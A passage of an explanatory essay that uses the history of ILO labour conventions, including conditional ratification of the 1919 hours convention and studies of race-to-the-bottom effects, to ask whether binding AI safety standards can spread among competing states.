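# What the history of international labour conventions teaches about coordinating AI safety standards

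## How an international labour convention works, and the question for AI

International labour conventions are treaties on working conditions. Each one binds only the states that ratify, or formally accept, it. Nearly all of them come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, where governments, employers and workers adopt labour standards together. Governments have used these treaties to shorten the working day and keep children out of factories, but some have repeatedly worried that the first country to accept a rule would lose trade to countries that did not. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar worry. Can binding AI safety rules spread between countries when each fears that adopting them first will put it at a competitive disadvantage?

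Such rules would fall mainly on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A developer would have to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and write a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Outside inspectors would need enough access to check the tests and the argument. The most demanding rules would also limit how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Developers would have to spend time or money to comply with all of these rules, while rivals in countries without them would not.

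### Why labour is a useful comparison

The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) describes the same problem in its preamble, which calls any nation's failure to adopt "humane conditions of labour" an obstacle to other nations that wish to improve their own. The ILO's founders, writing just after the First World War, also feared that hardship at work would cause enough unrest to threaten peace. But a country can relieve hardship at home by passing its own laws, so the reason to act by treaty is the obstacle that other countries create.

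Shi (2024), in *Labour regulation of international aviation*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden, calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries would both rather have an eight-hour day everywhere than nowhere. Each believes it does best if it keeps long hours while the other shortens them, and worst if it shortens them alone. If neither can count on the other, both keep long hours and end up with the result they like less. In a race to the bottom, states weaken existing rules, or refuse new ones, to avoid losing trade or investment to laxer rivals. A treaty offers a way out if it gives each country good reason to expect that the other will act too. Governments tried this before the ILO existed, in a 1906 treaty against the use of white phosphorus in matches.

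Governments' fear of being undercut by countries with lower labour standards may be exaggerated. The ILO's *Rules of the Game* (2019), an introduction to its standards, presents shared minimum rules as a protection against undercutting, but it also reports little evidence that countries which ignore labour standards are more competitive. The ILO has an obvious interest in that finding. Even if the fear is exaggerated, a government that expects to lose trade will hesitate to adopt a convention.

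The comparison with AI has its limits. Every country has employers, but only a few companies in a few countries train frontier models. Bad factory conditions mostly hurt the people in the factory, whereas a dangerous model could do harm in other countries, so governments have a more direct stake in each other's AI rules than in each other's labour rules.

### From the agenda to the vote

The newest convention, No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy, is a good worked example. The ILO adopted it in June 2026 to cover people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers, couriers and online data workers. It regulates the automated systems that platforms use to manage workers, but it is not an AI safety treaty. Its text never mentions artificial intelligence by name, according to the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*.

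The ILO has 187 member states. Each may send four delegates to its annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Governments must choose the last two in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. All four vote individually, so a workers' delegate can vote against their own government. If a government nominates an employers' delegate but no workers' delegate, or the reverse, that delegate may speak but not vote.

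Between conferences, a Governing Body of 56 people runs the organisation. Half represent governments, and the rest are split equally between employers and workers. Ten of the government seats belong to the states "of chief industrial importance". From the start, countries disagreed about which states qualified. Harold Butler, the secretary-general of the first conference, recalls in *The First International Labour Conference, 1919* that India protested at its exclusion from the list. He also recalls that delegates from outside Europe carried a motion of disapproval by 44 votes to 39 because Europeans held 20 of the 24 seats at the time.

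A convention begins when the Governing Body puts a subject on the conference agenda. The International Labour Office, the ILO's permanent staff, then surveys law and practice in the member states and sends out a questionnaire on what a new instrument might contain. Governments, employers and workers comment, and the conference holds a first discussion. The Office then drafts the text and collects more comments, and a later session of the conference debates the draft line by line. For platform work this took about three years. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the subject went on the agenda in 2023 and was negotiated in 2025 and 2026.

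That is slow by the standards of AI, but Butler credited the preparation with the success of the 1919 conference, which produced six conventions in five weeks, on matters from working hours to maternity. Delegates could see from the advance reports where they already agreed, so they spent their time on their disagreements. Butler had helped to organise the conference, so he was hardly a neutral judge of it, but the ILO still works in much the same way.

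Adoption takes two-thirds of the votes cast. No. 193 passed easily, with 406 votes in favour, 8 against and 36 abstentions. The total exceeds the number of member states because delegates vote individually. Winning that majority required cautious wording. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) attributes the caution to the compromises that governments, employers and workers had to make. De Stefano, a labour lawyer, assisted the workers' side during the talks. Under the pay clause of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), for example, a ratifying state must ensure that platform employees receive at least any applicable minimum wage, but for self-employed workers it need only "give consideration" to doing the same.

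### From the vote to the workplace

The vote does not oblige any state to apply the convention, and a government can vote for a text and never ratify it. But the ILO constitution requires every member, however it voted, to bring a new convention before the authority that can act on it, normally the national parliament, within a year of the end of the conference, or within 18 months in exceptional circumstances. For No. 193, those deadlines fall in June and December 2027.

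After that, each country is free to ratify or not. If parliament says no, the government only has to report, when the Governing Body asks, on its law and practice in the area and on the obstacles to ratification. Some countries seem likely to refuse to ratify No. 193. HRD's *Gig workers win landmark global labour protections in ILO treaty* lists the United States and New Zealand among the countries that voted against it, and the employment law firm Littler, in *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, considers American ratification unlikely.

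A modern convention usually comes into force twelve months after two states have ratified it, and then for each later state twelve months after its own ratification. Any two states are enough, so two countries with hardly any platform workers could bring No. 193 into force. An early ratifier takes on all the convention's duties even if its main competitors never ratify. The ordinary form of convention therefore does little to reduce the fear of going first, because it gives states a common text but no assurance that their rivals will adopt it.

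A state that ratifies a convention must then give it effect in national law. In some countries a ratified treaty has the force of law automatically. Even there, according to the ILO's handbook of procedures (2019), the government must remove conflicts with older statutes, set penalties where they are needed and make sure that courts, employers and labour inspectors know about the change. Elsewhere parliament has to pass new legislation. No. 193 also allows states to apply its terms through collective agreements or court decisions.

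The ratifying state is responsible for checking on employers. The enforcement article of No. 193 is a single sentence requiring each state to ensure that "mechanisms are in place" to enforce the relevant national laws. It does not specify how many inspectors are needed or what powers they should have. The ILO supervises governments through regular reports and a set of complaint procedures.

A state can leave a convention by denunciation, the formal act of ending its acceptance, but only at long intervals. Under No. 193, a state can first give notice ten years after the convention enters into force. It has one year to do so, and its exit takes effect a year after it gives notice. A state that does not give notice during that year is bound for another ten years. If No. 193 entered into force at the start of 2028, for instance, no ratifying state could give notice before 2038. Leaving the ILO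 does not cancel these obligations.

Long commitments reassure a country that has tightened its rules, because its rivals cannot quickly drop theirs. But such commitments suit a fast-moving technology less well. The ILO's *The role of technology in shaping treaty-making practice*, submitted to the United Nations before the talks on No. 193, mentioned a proposal for a faster and simpler way to amend the new platform standards as technology changed. The final convention contains no such procedure. To update it, the conference would have to adopt a revising convention, which states would then have to ratify.

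### Recommendations and flexibility clauses

The conference can also adopt a recommendation, which gives non-binding guidance. A recommendation needs the same two-thirds majority as a convention, and governments must also put it before their legislatures, but they do not ratify it. The conference often adopts the two as a pair, with the principles in the convention and the detail in the recommendation. It can adopt a recommendation alone when it judges that a subject is not yet suitable for a binding text.

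Even a binding text has to fit countries with very different means. The constitution requires the conference to take account of places where climate or the "imperfect development of industrial organization" makes conditions substantially different. Drafters do this partly by leaving the level of a standard open. The minimum-wage conventions, for example, set no figure and require only that a state have machinery for fixing one. Drafters also write flexibility clauses, which let some states meet a lower standard, phase a standard in or exclude some sectors. Under the 1952 convention on social security, a ratifying state may accept as few as three of the nine branches of benefit, provided that at least one comes from a shorter list of five, and may also claim temporary exceptions.

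No. 193 has a narrower clause, which lets a state exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where "special problems of a substantial nature" arise, after consulting employers' and workers' organisations. The state must name the excluded groups and give its reasons in its first report to the ILO, and say in later reports what it has done to bring them in. In The Express Tribune's *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at ILO*, Jeroen Beirnaert of the International Trade Union Confederation sees a risk that some workers will be left out, though states will at least have to justify excluding them.

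States may use only the exceptions that a convention offers. In many treaties a government can attach a reservation, a declaration that it does not accept a particular term. The ILO does not allow reservations, because they would let one government remove on its own a term that employers and workers had also bargained over. The drafting of flexibility clauses therefore matters a great deal. Poorer states stay out if the clauses are too strict, but if they are too loose, two countries can ratify the same convention and have quite different obligations.

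### Ratification, law and practice

Success can therefore mean at least three things: states ratified a convention, their laws changed, or practice changed in workplaces.

Ratification is the easiest to count, and the ILO publicly records it in its NORMLEX database. By 1 January 2019, the eight conventions that the ILO then classed as fundamental, on subjects such as forced labour and child labour, had 1,376 ratifications, or 92 per cent of the number possible.

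The number of ratifications is a poor guide to national law, and can overstate or understate how many countries meet a convention's standard. Some countries revise their laws first and ratify once they comply. Others ratify quickly and revise their laws afterwards, and some copy a convention into their own law without ever ratifying it. The order also matters for judging a convention's effect, since it may have changed very little in a state that ratified because it already met the standard.

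Practice is the hardest to measure, and the rules exist to change it. A high score on ratification can accompany a low score on practice, because ratifying takes one decision while enforcement takes inspectors, courts and money every year. Shi, drawing on the legal scholar Brian Langille, says the ILO's weak enforcement is a significant reason national labour laws still differ so much.

This could happen under No. 193. A country might ratify it and pass a law entitling every courier to a written explanation when a platform closes their account. The platforms might then send everyone the same form letter, and no inspector might ever read one. An AI safety treaty could fail in the same way. A government might ratify it and require a safety case for every frontier model, but send the safety cases to an office that lacks the staff and access to test the developers' claims.

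## Does a strict rule cost the first countries that adopt it?

Some government has to accept a rule before enforcement can matter. The argument that the first countries to adopt a strict rule lose trade often combines three claims: that governments fear the loss, that the loss occurs, and that the fear changes which conventions governments ratify. One of these claims could be true while another is false. A government might fear a loss that never occurs, or blame foreign competition for its failure to ratify when the real obstacle is a domestic lobby.

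### A small model of the fear

Suppose a country is considering an eight-hour day. It would gain b at home, from healthier workers for example, and pay c to apply the rule. It would also lose some trade to rivals that still work longer hours. Call the share of rivals that have already adopted the rule q, and let d be the amount the country would lose if none of them had. The loss is then d(1 − q), and the country adopts when

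b − c − d(1 − q) > 0

Setting the left side to zero and solving for q gives the adoption threshold, the share of rivals that must adopt a rule before adopting it pays for one more country:

q* = 1 − (b − c)/d

In the invented examples below, c and d stay the same and only the benefit at home changes.

| Country | b | c | d | Net gain if it adopts alone | Net gain if all rivals have adopted | Threshold q* |
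|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 10 | 4 | 5 | +1 | +6 | −0.2 |
| Waiting | 6 | 4 | 5 | −3 | +2 | 0.6 |
| Unwilling | 3 | 4 | 5 | −6 | −1 | 1.2 |

The willing country gains even if it adopts alone, so its threshold is below zero. The waiting country would lose 3 by going first but gain 2 if all its rivals had adopted, and it breaks even once 60 per cent of them have. The unwilling country never adopts, even if all the others do, because the rule costs more to apply than it is worth at home.

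If every country is a waiting country and none has adopted the rule, each keeps waiting, although all would gain 2 by adopting together. A waiting country that expects either all its rivals or none to follow at once should go first only if it puts the chance of their following above 60 per cent. A treaty can provide some of the assurance it needs about its rivals, for instance by letting a ratification take effect only once named rivals have ratified too. Assurance doesn't help an unwilling country, which needs a payment for adopting or a penalty for staying out.

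A country may also benefit when others adopt the rule, for example through the more secure peace that the ILO's founders hoped for. Suppose each country gains 4 when its rivals adopt. It gets the 4 whether or not it adopts the rule itself, so the benefit does not change its own choice. Even unwilling countries would now do better if they all adopted, because each would get 3 instead of 0. But each would get 4 by staying out while the others adopted, so they all stay out and get 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Shi described. The waiting country, by contrast, prefers to adopt once its rivals have. Game theorists call that an assurance game.

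The economist Thomas Palley models labour standards as a prisoner's dilemma, while the legal scholar Alan Hyde sees at least some of them as an assurance game, according to the political scientists Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi (2011) in *Why do states commit to international labour standards?*. The difference may be small in practice because, as Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi point out, governments often cannot tell whether a rival would cheat. When they can't, they may need inspections just as intrusive in an assurance game as in a prisoner's dilemma.

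The model leaves out the customers that a country may win from adopters by staying out, which could matter a good deal. If that gain grew in proportion to adoption and reached 5 when all rivals had adopted, adopting would leave the waiting country 3 worse off no matter how many rivals had adopted, so it would have no threshold. The economists Chau and Kanbur (2001), in *The Adoption of International Labor Standards Conventions*, note that in theory a rival's higher standards can make a country either more or less willing to raise its own, depending on the demand for imports. Whether thresholds exist is therefore partly an empirical question.

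### How old the fear is

Governments have clearly feared that adopting a strict rule first would put them at a disadvantage. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi quote the French statesman Jacques Necker, who wrote in 1788 that a country which abolished the day of rest would gain an advantage only until others did the same. Sales would then return to their previous levels, and everyone would have lost the day off.

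In 1885 Chancellor Bismarck told the German parliament that Germany could fix a normal working day by itself only if it had a Chinese wall around it and supplied all its own needs. Otherwise the United States, England and "every industrial country" would have to join an agreement, which he thought impossible. In the model's terms, he put Germany's threshold close to 1.

The same fear could also make a government push for a treaty. British officials took the lead in designing the ILO partly because Britain already had some of the strictest labour rules. They reasoned that when free competition returned after the First World War, Britain would struggle to improve or even maintain wages and conditions in its export industries unless competitors applied similar standards. Yet Britain declined to ratify the ILO's first convention, on working hours.

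But speeches are weak evidence of motive. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi warn that politicians may have used foreign competition as a respectable argument for positions they held for domestic reasons. They add that the argument may still have decided the outcome in some cases.

### Whether the loss occurs

Economists have studied whether ratifying countries lose trade or growth, with mixed results. Chau and Kanbur summarise the early work. In 1996 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, found no relationship between ratifying ILO conventions and exports. A year later the economist Jai Mah found that countries which had ratified certain core conventions did worse as exporters. Palley found that ratifying the convention on freedom of association was associated with higher economic growth, but Martín Rama found no significant link between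 growth in Latin America and the number of conventions ratified. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi list about ten studies of exports and foreign investment from 1996 to 2006 and also call their conclusions mixed.

These results give some support to the ILO's view that low standards bring little competitive advantage, but the support is weaker than it seems because many of the studies measured labour standards by ratification. A state that ratifies a convention without enforcing it puts no new burden on its employers, so ratification should not hurt its exports. Where a study finds no loss, the rules may have cost employers little, or the state may not have enforced them.

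In the model, willing countries adopt first, and one reason they are willing is that the rule costs them little. Comparing countries that ratified with countries that did not may therefore understate what the rule would cost the reluctant ones. Figures for a whole economy can also hide a heavy loss in a single industry, which may be the one lobbying the government.

Still, nobody has found a large and consistent loss from the core conventions. This matters because a government acts on the loss it expects, which may be bigger than the real one. If the waiting country learned that d was 2.5 and not 5, it would adopt the rule once 20 per cent of its rivals had, instead of waiting for 60 per cent. If it learned that d was below 2, it would adopt alone. Good evidence about the loss could therefore partly substitute for a treaty.

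### Whether the fear changes what governments ratify

Most ILO conventions attract few ratifications at first. In *The ratification of ILO conventions*, Boockmann (2001) studied conventions adopted between 1975 and 1995 and estimated that a country had only about a 13 per cent chance of ratifying one within ten years. He found that ratification in industrialised countries depended on domestic politics, so foreign competition may not explain every refusal.

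If the fear matters, though, countries should be more likely to ratify after their rivals have. Chau and Kanbur tested this on 97 countries between 1950 and 1992, using four core conventions on collective bargaining (No. 98), forced labour (No. 105), discrimination (No. 111) and the minimum working age (No. 138). For each year, they estimated the chance that a country yet to ratify would do so, and how that chance changed with the number of its peers that had already ratified. They defined peers in three ways: by main type of export, by level of development and by region.

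They found that countries did tend to follow their peers on collective bargaining and forced labour. For collective bargaining, the first ratification among countries with the same type of export raised a country's chance of ratifying in a given year by about 13 per cent, and the first in its region raised it by about 26 per cent. (These are proportional increases, so a chance of 10 per cent would become 11.3 or 12.6 per cent.) Each later ratification added less, and among countries with the same type of export the estimated effect disappeared after about the fourteenth.

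Chau and Kanbur found no significant peer effect for discrimination or the minimum age, though the minimum-age result deserves little weight because it rests on only 24 ratifications. They also found that openness to trade made no significant difference to ratification of any of the four conventions. This counts against a simple version of the fear that early adopters lose out, because countries that trade more should have more to lose.

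The differences between groups of countries fit the model better. When Chau and Kanbur separated rich countries from poor ones, they found that only developing countries followed their peers on these two conventions. For collective bargaining, they also grouped countries by the OECD's four ratings of how well they protected union rights, and found the effect only in the two lowest groups. Countries that already met the standard had little to lose by ratifying, so they had less reason to wait for others.

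But a government may follow its peers for reasons unrelated to trade, such as not wanting to look backward when its neighbours have ratified. In some versions of their analysis of collective bargaining, Chau and Kanbur tested the influence of countries with similar exports alongside that of countries in the same region or at a similar level of development. The effect of similar exports then disappeared, while developing countries still followed their neighbours and countries at their own level of development. However, the export groups were crude. Chau and Kanbur used only five, and assigned countries to them by what they exported between 1988 and 1992, even when studying ratifications in the 1950s.

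Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi (2014), in *Why do states commit to international labor standards?*, made a more careful attempt to tell rivalry from peer pressure. They studied seven core conventions and 187 countries between 1948 and 2009, and found strong evidence that governments were more likely to ratify when their trade rivals had done so, and also when countries in their social peer groups had. In the appendices, they instead measured rivalry by how closely two countries' exports matched across 17 sectors. Rivals' ratifications still made a significant difference for every convention except the one on minimum age.

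The evidence on trade rivals was weaker in the 2011 draft by Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi, which covered 1960 to 1999. It found a significant effect of rivals for only one of the seven conventions, on the abolition of forced labour. Countries that belonged to many of the same international organisations influenced each other on five. The draft measured rivalry differently, started after dozens of countries had already ratified some of the conventions, and counted only other countries' ratifications in the previous five years. The published study is the better guide because it covers more years, but the result changes so much with the period and the measure that the strength of the rivalry effect remains uncertain.

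In their appendices, Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi identify 14 cases in which a country ratified a convention when hardly any of its trade rivals or social peers had. Britain, Norway and Sweden, for example, ratified the convention on freedom of association in 1949, and Austria, Finland, Israel, Mexico and the Netherlands followed in 1950. Most of these early movers were democracies with above-average incomes. They look like the model's willing countries, though some may already have met the standard. No country ratified the conventions on equal pay, the abolition of forced labour or the minimum age so far ahead of its rivals and peers, so those drafting a treaty cannot count on willing countries to start it off.

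Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi suspected that ratification by other countries helps most when a convention's domestic supporters are strong enough to use the example but too weak to win without it. In the appendices, they tested this on the equal pay convention, using the share of women in parliament as a rough measure of support. Among democracies, ratification by peers mattered where women held between about 3 and 13 per cent of the seats, but made no clear difference where they held fewer or more. The evidence is thin, since even the result for the middle group was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the other two groups contained 15 and 9 ratifications.

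### Whether ratifying costs anything

These studies bear on the fear only if ratifying places some burden on a country. Chau and Kanbur thought it did. They reasoned that if a state could ratify a convention and then ignore it without further consequences, nothing about a country should predict whether it ratified. Since legal traditions and peers did predict it, they concluded that breaking a ratified convention must have consequences, and that countries which ratify probably have higher standards than they would otherwise have had. But this assumes that the rewards of ratifying don't depend on a country's legal tradition or peers. Peer pressure could easily make ratifying more rewarding without making the rules any harder to ignore.

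Later work gives more reason for doubt. *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards* (Samwer, 2018) compared law and practice in 132 countries from 1981 to 2011 and found that the ILO's 1998 shift to promoting a few core principles had not improved labour standards overall, although conventions could help in countries moving towards democracy. *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* (Peksen and Blanton, 2017) covered the same years and found that countries which had ratified core conventions tended to respect workers' rights less. This does not prove that ratifying made things worse, since governments with poor records may have had more reason to ratify to improve their reputations.

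The economist Robert Flanagan found that countries suffered negligible penalties for failing to ratify (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2002). He also noticed that many of the countries that had ratified all the fundamental conventions were fairly poor and had bad working conditions, and thought this showed "something fishy" in the race-to-the-bottom argument. It could just as well show that ratifying demands little of a government. One that ratifies and enforces nothing bears neither c nor d, so it has no reason to wait for its rivals to ratify.

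The United States, by contrast, had ratified only two of the eight fundamental conventions at the time, although it had strong domestic laws on the subjects they cover. Ratification alone therefore cannot show whether competition weakens labour standards.

### Whether competition has lowered standards in practice

In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) examined whether trade had worsened the protection of union rights in practice. They used one set of ratings for 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and another for 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. Both showed protection getting worse in many countries while world trade was growing, which is consistent with a race to the bottom but does not show that trade caused the decline.

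The researchers first worked out which countries competed with each other. They compared exports by fairly specific product groups, so that a country selling wood products did not count as a rival of one selling steel. They also gave more weight to bigger exporters, since changes in China should matter more to Cambodia than changes in Cambodia matter to China. They then identified years in which union rights had got worse among a country's competitors, taken together, and checked whether the country's own practices got worse a year later. Because countries influence each other in both directions, they also used differences in competitors' politics to isolate changes that the country itself had not caused.

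A race to the bottom would have produced a clearly positive number. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi got 0.004 with the first set of ratings and −0.025 with the second. The standard errors, which measure uncertainty, were 0.025 and 0.060, so neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The researchers also found no evidence of a "regulatory chill", in which competition stops governments from raising standards. One of the many alternative versions they tried gave weak evidence of a race to the bottom, but it sorted all exports into just ten broad categories.

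This contradicts earlier research. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that when other countries cut their standards, a country tended to cut its own. The effect was stronger in enforcement than in law, as one would expect if governments want to compete without being seen to repeal anything. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi object that such studies mix improvements with deteriorations. If countries improve their standards together, the figures will show them influencing each other even without a race to the bottom.

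The objection is a good one, but the two studies also examined different kinds of competition. Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for foreign investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied competition for exports and say their result may not apply to investment. A country might not lower its standards to compete for exports but still lower them to attract a factory. Theory does not settle the matter either. In Im and McLaren's model in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, globalisation makes countries richer, which leads them to choose stricter standards than they would in isolation. But when more countries join the world economy, standards can rise or fall, depending on whom a country competes with.

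The kind of rule probably matters too. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi measured only union rights, which may not cost investors much straight away. A law that lets workers bargain does not itself raise pay, whereas a limit on hours or a ban on quick dismissals affects costs at once. *Unravelling the 'race to the bottom' argument* (Messerschmidt and Janz, 2020) separated the two kinds of rule in the laws of up to 75 developing countries between 1982 and 2010. It found that where more foreign investment came in, legal protection of collective rights was better but rules on hours, dismissal and contracts were weaker. The second effect was smaller, and it did not appear when the analysis used the total stock of foreign investment instead of the yearly flow.

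Their study shows which laws are associated with foreign investment, but not that a country will lose investors if it tightens its rules. Still, the result fits Messerschmidt and Janz's report that Latin American governments in the 1980s and 1990s loosened their laws on working conditions far more often than their laws on collective rights. Colombia and Guatemala in the early 1990s, and Panama later in the decade, even strengthened collective rights while weakening the rules on conditions.

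So the lack of a race to the bottom in union rights is only limited reassurance about rules that cost companies money directly, as mandatory safety testing of AI models would. Among labour standards, the closest parallel is a limit on working hours, the subject of the ILO's first convention.

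## Working hours: ratification that waited for rivals

The ILO's 1919 conference in Washington adopted the convention on working hours in industry by more than 80 votes to 2, with employers as well as workers in favour. Several governments then declined to bind themselves until their main competitors did, and some of those competitors never ratified. The eight-hour day became normal in much of the industrial world anyway, including in countries that did not ratify.

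### The rule and its exceptions

The International Labour Organisation's *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919* limits work to eight hours a day and 48 a week in mines, factories, construction and land transport. It does not cover shops, offices or farms. Within industry, it exempts managers, staff in confidential posts and businesses that employ only members of one family.

The convention allows many exceptions to the limit. People who work a short Saturday may work up to nine hours on other days. Shift workers may work longer on some days if their hours average eight a day and 48 a week over three weeks. In processes that have to run day and night, the average may reach 56 hours a week. Employers may exceed the limit after an accident or for urgent repairs. Governments may permit overtime for exceptional pressure of work, paid at no less than one and a quarter times the normal rate.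 They must first consult any employers' and workers' organisations and set a maximum number of extra hours, but the convention doesn't limit how high that maximum can be.

The conference wrote separate terms for some countries. Japanese workers aged 15 or over could work 57 hours a week, or 60 in raw silk, but underground miners kept the 48-hour limit. India's limit was 60 hours a week in mines, some railway work and factories already covered by its factory laws. China, Persia and Siam had no limit until a later conference could consider one, and Greece and Romania got up to three extra years to comply.

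These concessions may have won some ratifications. Greece and Romania ratified first, which brought the convention into force in June 1921, and India followed a month later. Japan never ratified, and its special terms drew criticism in Britain. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1929), a member from Lancashire's cotton district called it absurd to hold Lancashire to 48 hours while Japanese mills worked 57.

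Another clause lets any government suspend the convention "in the event of war or other emergency endangering the national safety". The government decides for itself whether such an emergency exists. The clause sets no time limit and does not require the government to notify the ILO or give reasons.

The clause does not mention trade either. Belgium's own eight-hour law did, allowing the government to suspend the limits when the country needed more exports to pay for imports. Soudan (1926) pointed out in *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention de Washington*, a report to the Belgian parliament on whether to ratify, that the convention did not allow this. Lost export orders alone would not have justified a suspension. But a government could have called a trade crisis a danger to national safety, and the clause did not require anyone else to agree.

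### Ratifying on condition

Belgium passed its eight-hour law in June 1921. The law was stricter than the convention on most points, so ratifying would have required only small changes. But a majority of the parliamentary committee recommended waiting to see what France, Britain, Germany and Italy would do. In its report, quoted by Soudan, the committee warned that ratification would bind Belgium for eleven years, even if its competitors passed no such law or enforced one badly. Belgium depended on exports, and the committee feared that ratifying almost alone would ruin the country's industries and force some workers to emigrate.

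Belgium was therefore willing to adopt the eight-hour day before its rivals, but not to promise to keep it. The eleven years came from the exit rule, which, as in No. 193, required a state to wait ten years and then give a year's notice. Because the ten years ran from June 1921 for every state, those that ratified later were bound for less time. A state that ratified in early 1929 could have left in mid-1932. Yet in 1929 one British opponent still warned that ratification would bind Britain for eleven years.

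Other governments shared Belgium's difficulty. At the ILO's 1921 conference, a Dutch delegate, Nolens, asked whether states that were ready to ratify could find out which others were ready too. Albert Thomas, the ILO's director, replied that a legal adviser had told the Washington conference that a state could make its ratification conditional on ratification by others. The League of Nations would then register it only once those others had ratified.

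Several states took up the idea. In June 1928, according to Hansard (1928), Belgium, Bulgaria, Chile, Czechoslovakia, Greece, India, Luxembourg and Romania had ratified unconditionally. Austria, France, Italy and Latvia had ratified on condition that Britain and other countries did so. Hansard (1938) gives the terms:

| State | Year of ratification | Who else had to ratify |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1924 | The ILO's European members of chief industrial importance, and the neighbours with which Austria had economic relations |
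| Italy | 1924 | Belgium, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland |
| Latvia | 1925 | Any three states of chief industrial importance |
| France | 1927 | Britain and Germany |

Each condition made a country's ratification legally dependent on ratification by others, much as some AI developers now offer to slow down if their rivals do. The conditions were hard to meet because all four depended on major industrial countries. In 1927 the ILO's director reported that most other states said they were waiting for Britain. But British ratification alone would not have been enough, because France and Italy were waiting for Germany as well.

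A conditional ratification also required very little of the government that made it. In 1927 the French labour minister assured the Senate that France would not have to apply the convention, and could not be accused of breaching it, until Britain and Germany were fully bound. A senator reporting for the committee then observed that French employers had stopped opposing the convention because it placed no immediate burden on them. The condition therefore made ratification easier to pass, but it also made the vote weaker evidence that France would accept the burden once Britain and Germany were bound.

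Conditional ratification could also lead to deadlock. The French minister said that if Britain also ratified conditionally, France would wait until Britain's conditions had been met. If Britain had then made its ratification conditional on France's, each country would have been waiting for the other to be bound. Those terms would have allowed both to be bound, but also allowed neither ever to be. To prevent a deadlock, the two countries would have needed to agree on a date when both ratifications took effect. The British government circulated a memorandum on simultaneous ratification in 1925, but no such ratification followed.

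### Britain's objections in 1921

Britain had helped write the convention. The chief British delegate in Washington was George Barnes, a member of the War Cabinet, and another Briton, the trade unionist Tom Shaw, chaired the committee on hours. But in July 1921 the minister of labour, Thomas Macnamara, asked the House of Commons to approve a policy of not ratifying it.

Macnamara's reasons, recorded in Hansard (1921), were almost entirely domestic. Railway workers had an agreement that guaranteed them a 48-hour week, with regular Sunday duty on top at a higher rate of pay. Some grades worked every second or third Sunday, so their normal week could exceed the convention's limit. More generally, British unions and employers had negotiated many overtime agreements, but the convention did not recognise overtime as a regular part of industrial work. Macnamara did not want to override those agreements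 by law.

He also refused to ratify with reservations, arguing that if every country attached them, the convention could lose much of its value. He proposed asking the ILO for a more flexible text.

Barnes replied that the government was going back on its own instructions. While he was in Washington, it had telegraphed that the principle of the 48-hour week "should be adopted without qualification". It had also been willing to accept a provisional limit of 300 hours of overtime a year, and he thought the final text was more generous than that. He admitted that the railway agreement did not fit the convention, and proposed renegotiating the agreement or, failing that, excluding railways.

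Barnes brought up competition as a reason to ratify. Jute manufacturing was moving from Dundee to Calcutta, he said, where labour was cheaper, and India had just accepted a 60-hour week. If Britain wanted Indian mills to shorten their hours, it could hardly refuse to do the same.

### The London meeting of 1926

Shaw became minister of labour in the Labour government of 1924, and in July he introduced a bill to let Britain ratify. He also met his Belgian, French and German counterparts in Berne, where they went through the convention article by article. They agreed on most of it and thought they could all ratify. But Parliament had not passed Shaw's bill when the government fell.

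The Conservatives who replaced it doubted that the agreement was real. Arthur Steel-Maitland, the new minister of labour, later said that the answers to a 1925 questionnaire were quite different from those of the year before. So Britain invited Belgium, France, Germany and Italy to London to settle what the text meant. Before the meeting, Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin told the Commons that if the countries reached agreement, "we shall proceed to ratify".

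The ministers finished on 19 March 1926. They agreed to count as working time the hours when an employer required workers to be present. They also agreed that the convention covered railways, which could use the clause on exceptional pressure of work for any overtime they needed. The Spectator (1926) wrote that the original vote in Washington had meant very little, because countries could read the text differently and dodge it through overtime. British employers had feared that other countries would not honour the convention, but the magazine suggested they could now look forward to an end to competition in long hours.

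But the agreement bound nobody. Britain wanted to turn it into a formal amendment, while France and Italy wanted to treat it only as an interpretation. The agreement also covered only five countries, and other states could still interpret the convention in their own way. The ILO's Governing Body did not settle the matter because it did not believe it had the power to interpret conventions.

Within 15 months the agreement was breaking down. A member of parliament speaking for the railway companies told the Commons that their lawyers considered the London reading of the overtime clause wrong (Hansard, 1927). Steel-Maitland conceded that there might be some doubt. New questions had also come up, such as whether road haulage, which had grown quickly since 1919, counted as intermittent work.

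In March 1929 Steel-Maitland took a list of about 15 difficulties to the ILO in Geneva and asked it to begin revising the convention. The German and French ministers suggested attaching the London agreement to the convention as a protocol. According to Shaw, Steel-Maitland turned them down. Eight of the ten governments that voted backed the British resolution, but the workers' representatives voted against it and the employers abstained, so it failed.

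### How far competition explains the refusal

By 1927 the British case had changed. Steel-Maitland still talked about overtime, but he now worried about how other countries would apply the convention's wording. He argued that British courts would read it strictly and might forbid overtime that unions and employers had both accepted, while France might carry on as before. Under French railway rules, 12 hours of attendance could count as eight hours of work. Lord Balfour, a senior member of the government, said that the great industrial powers should all ratify and "should ratify the same thing".

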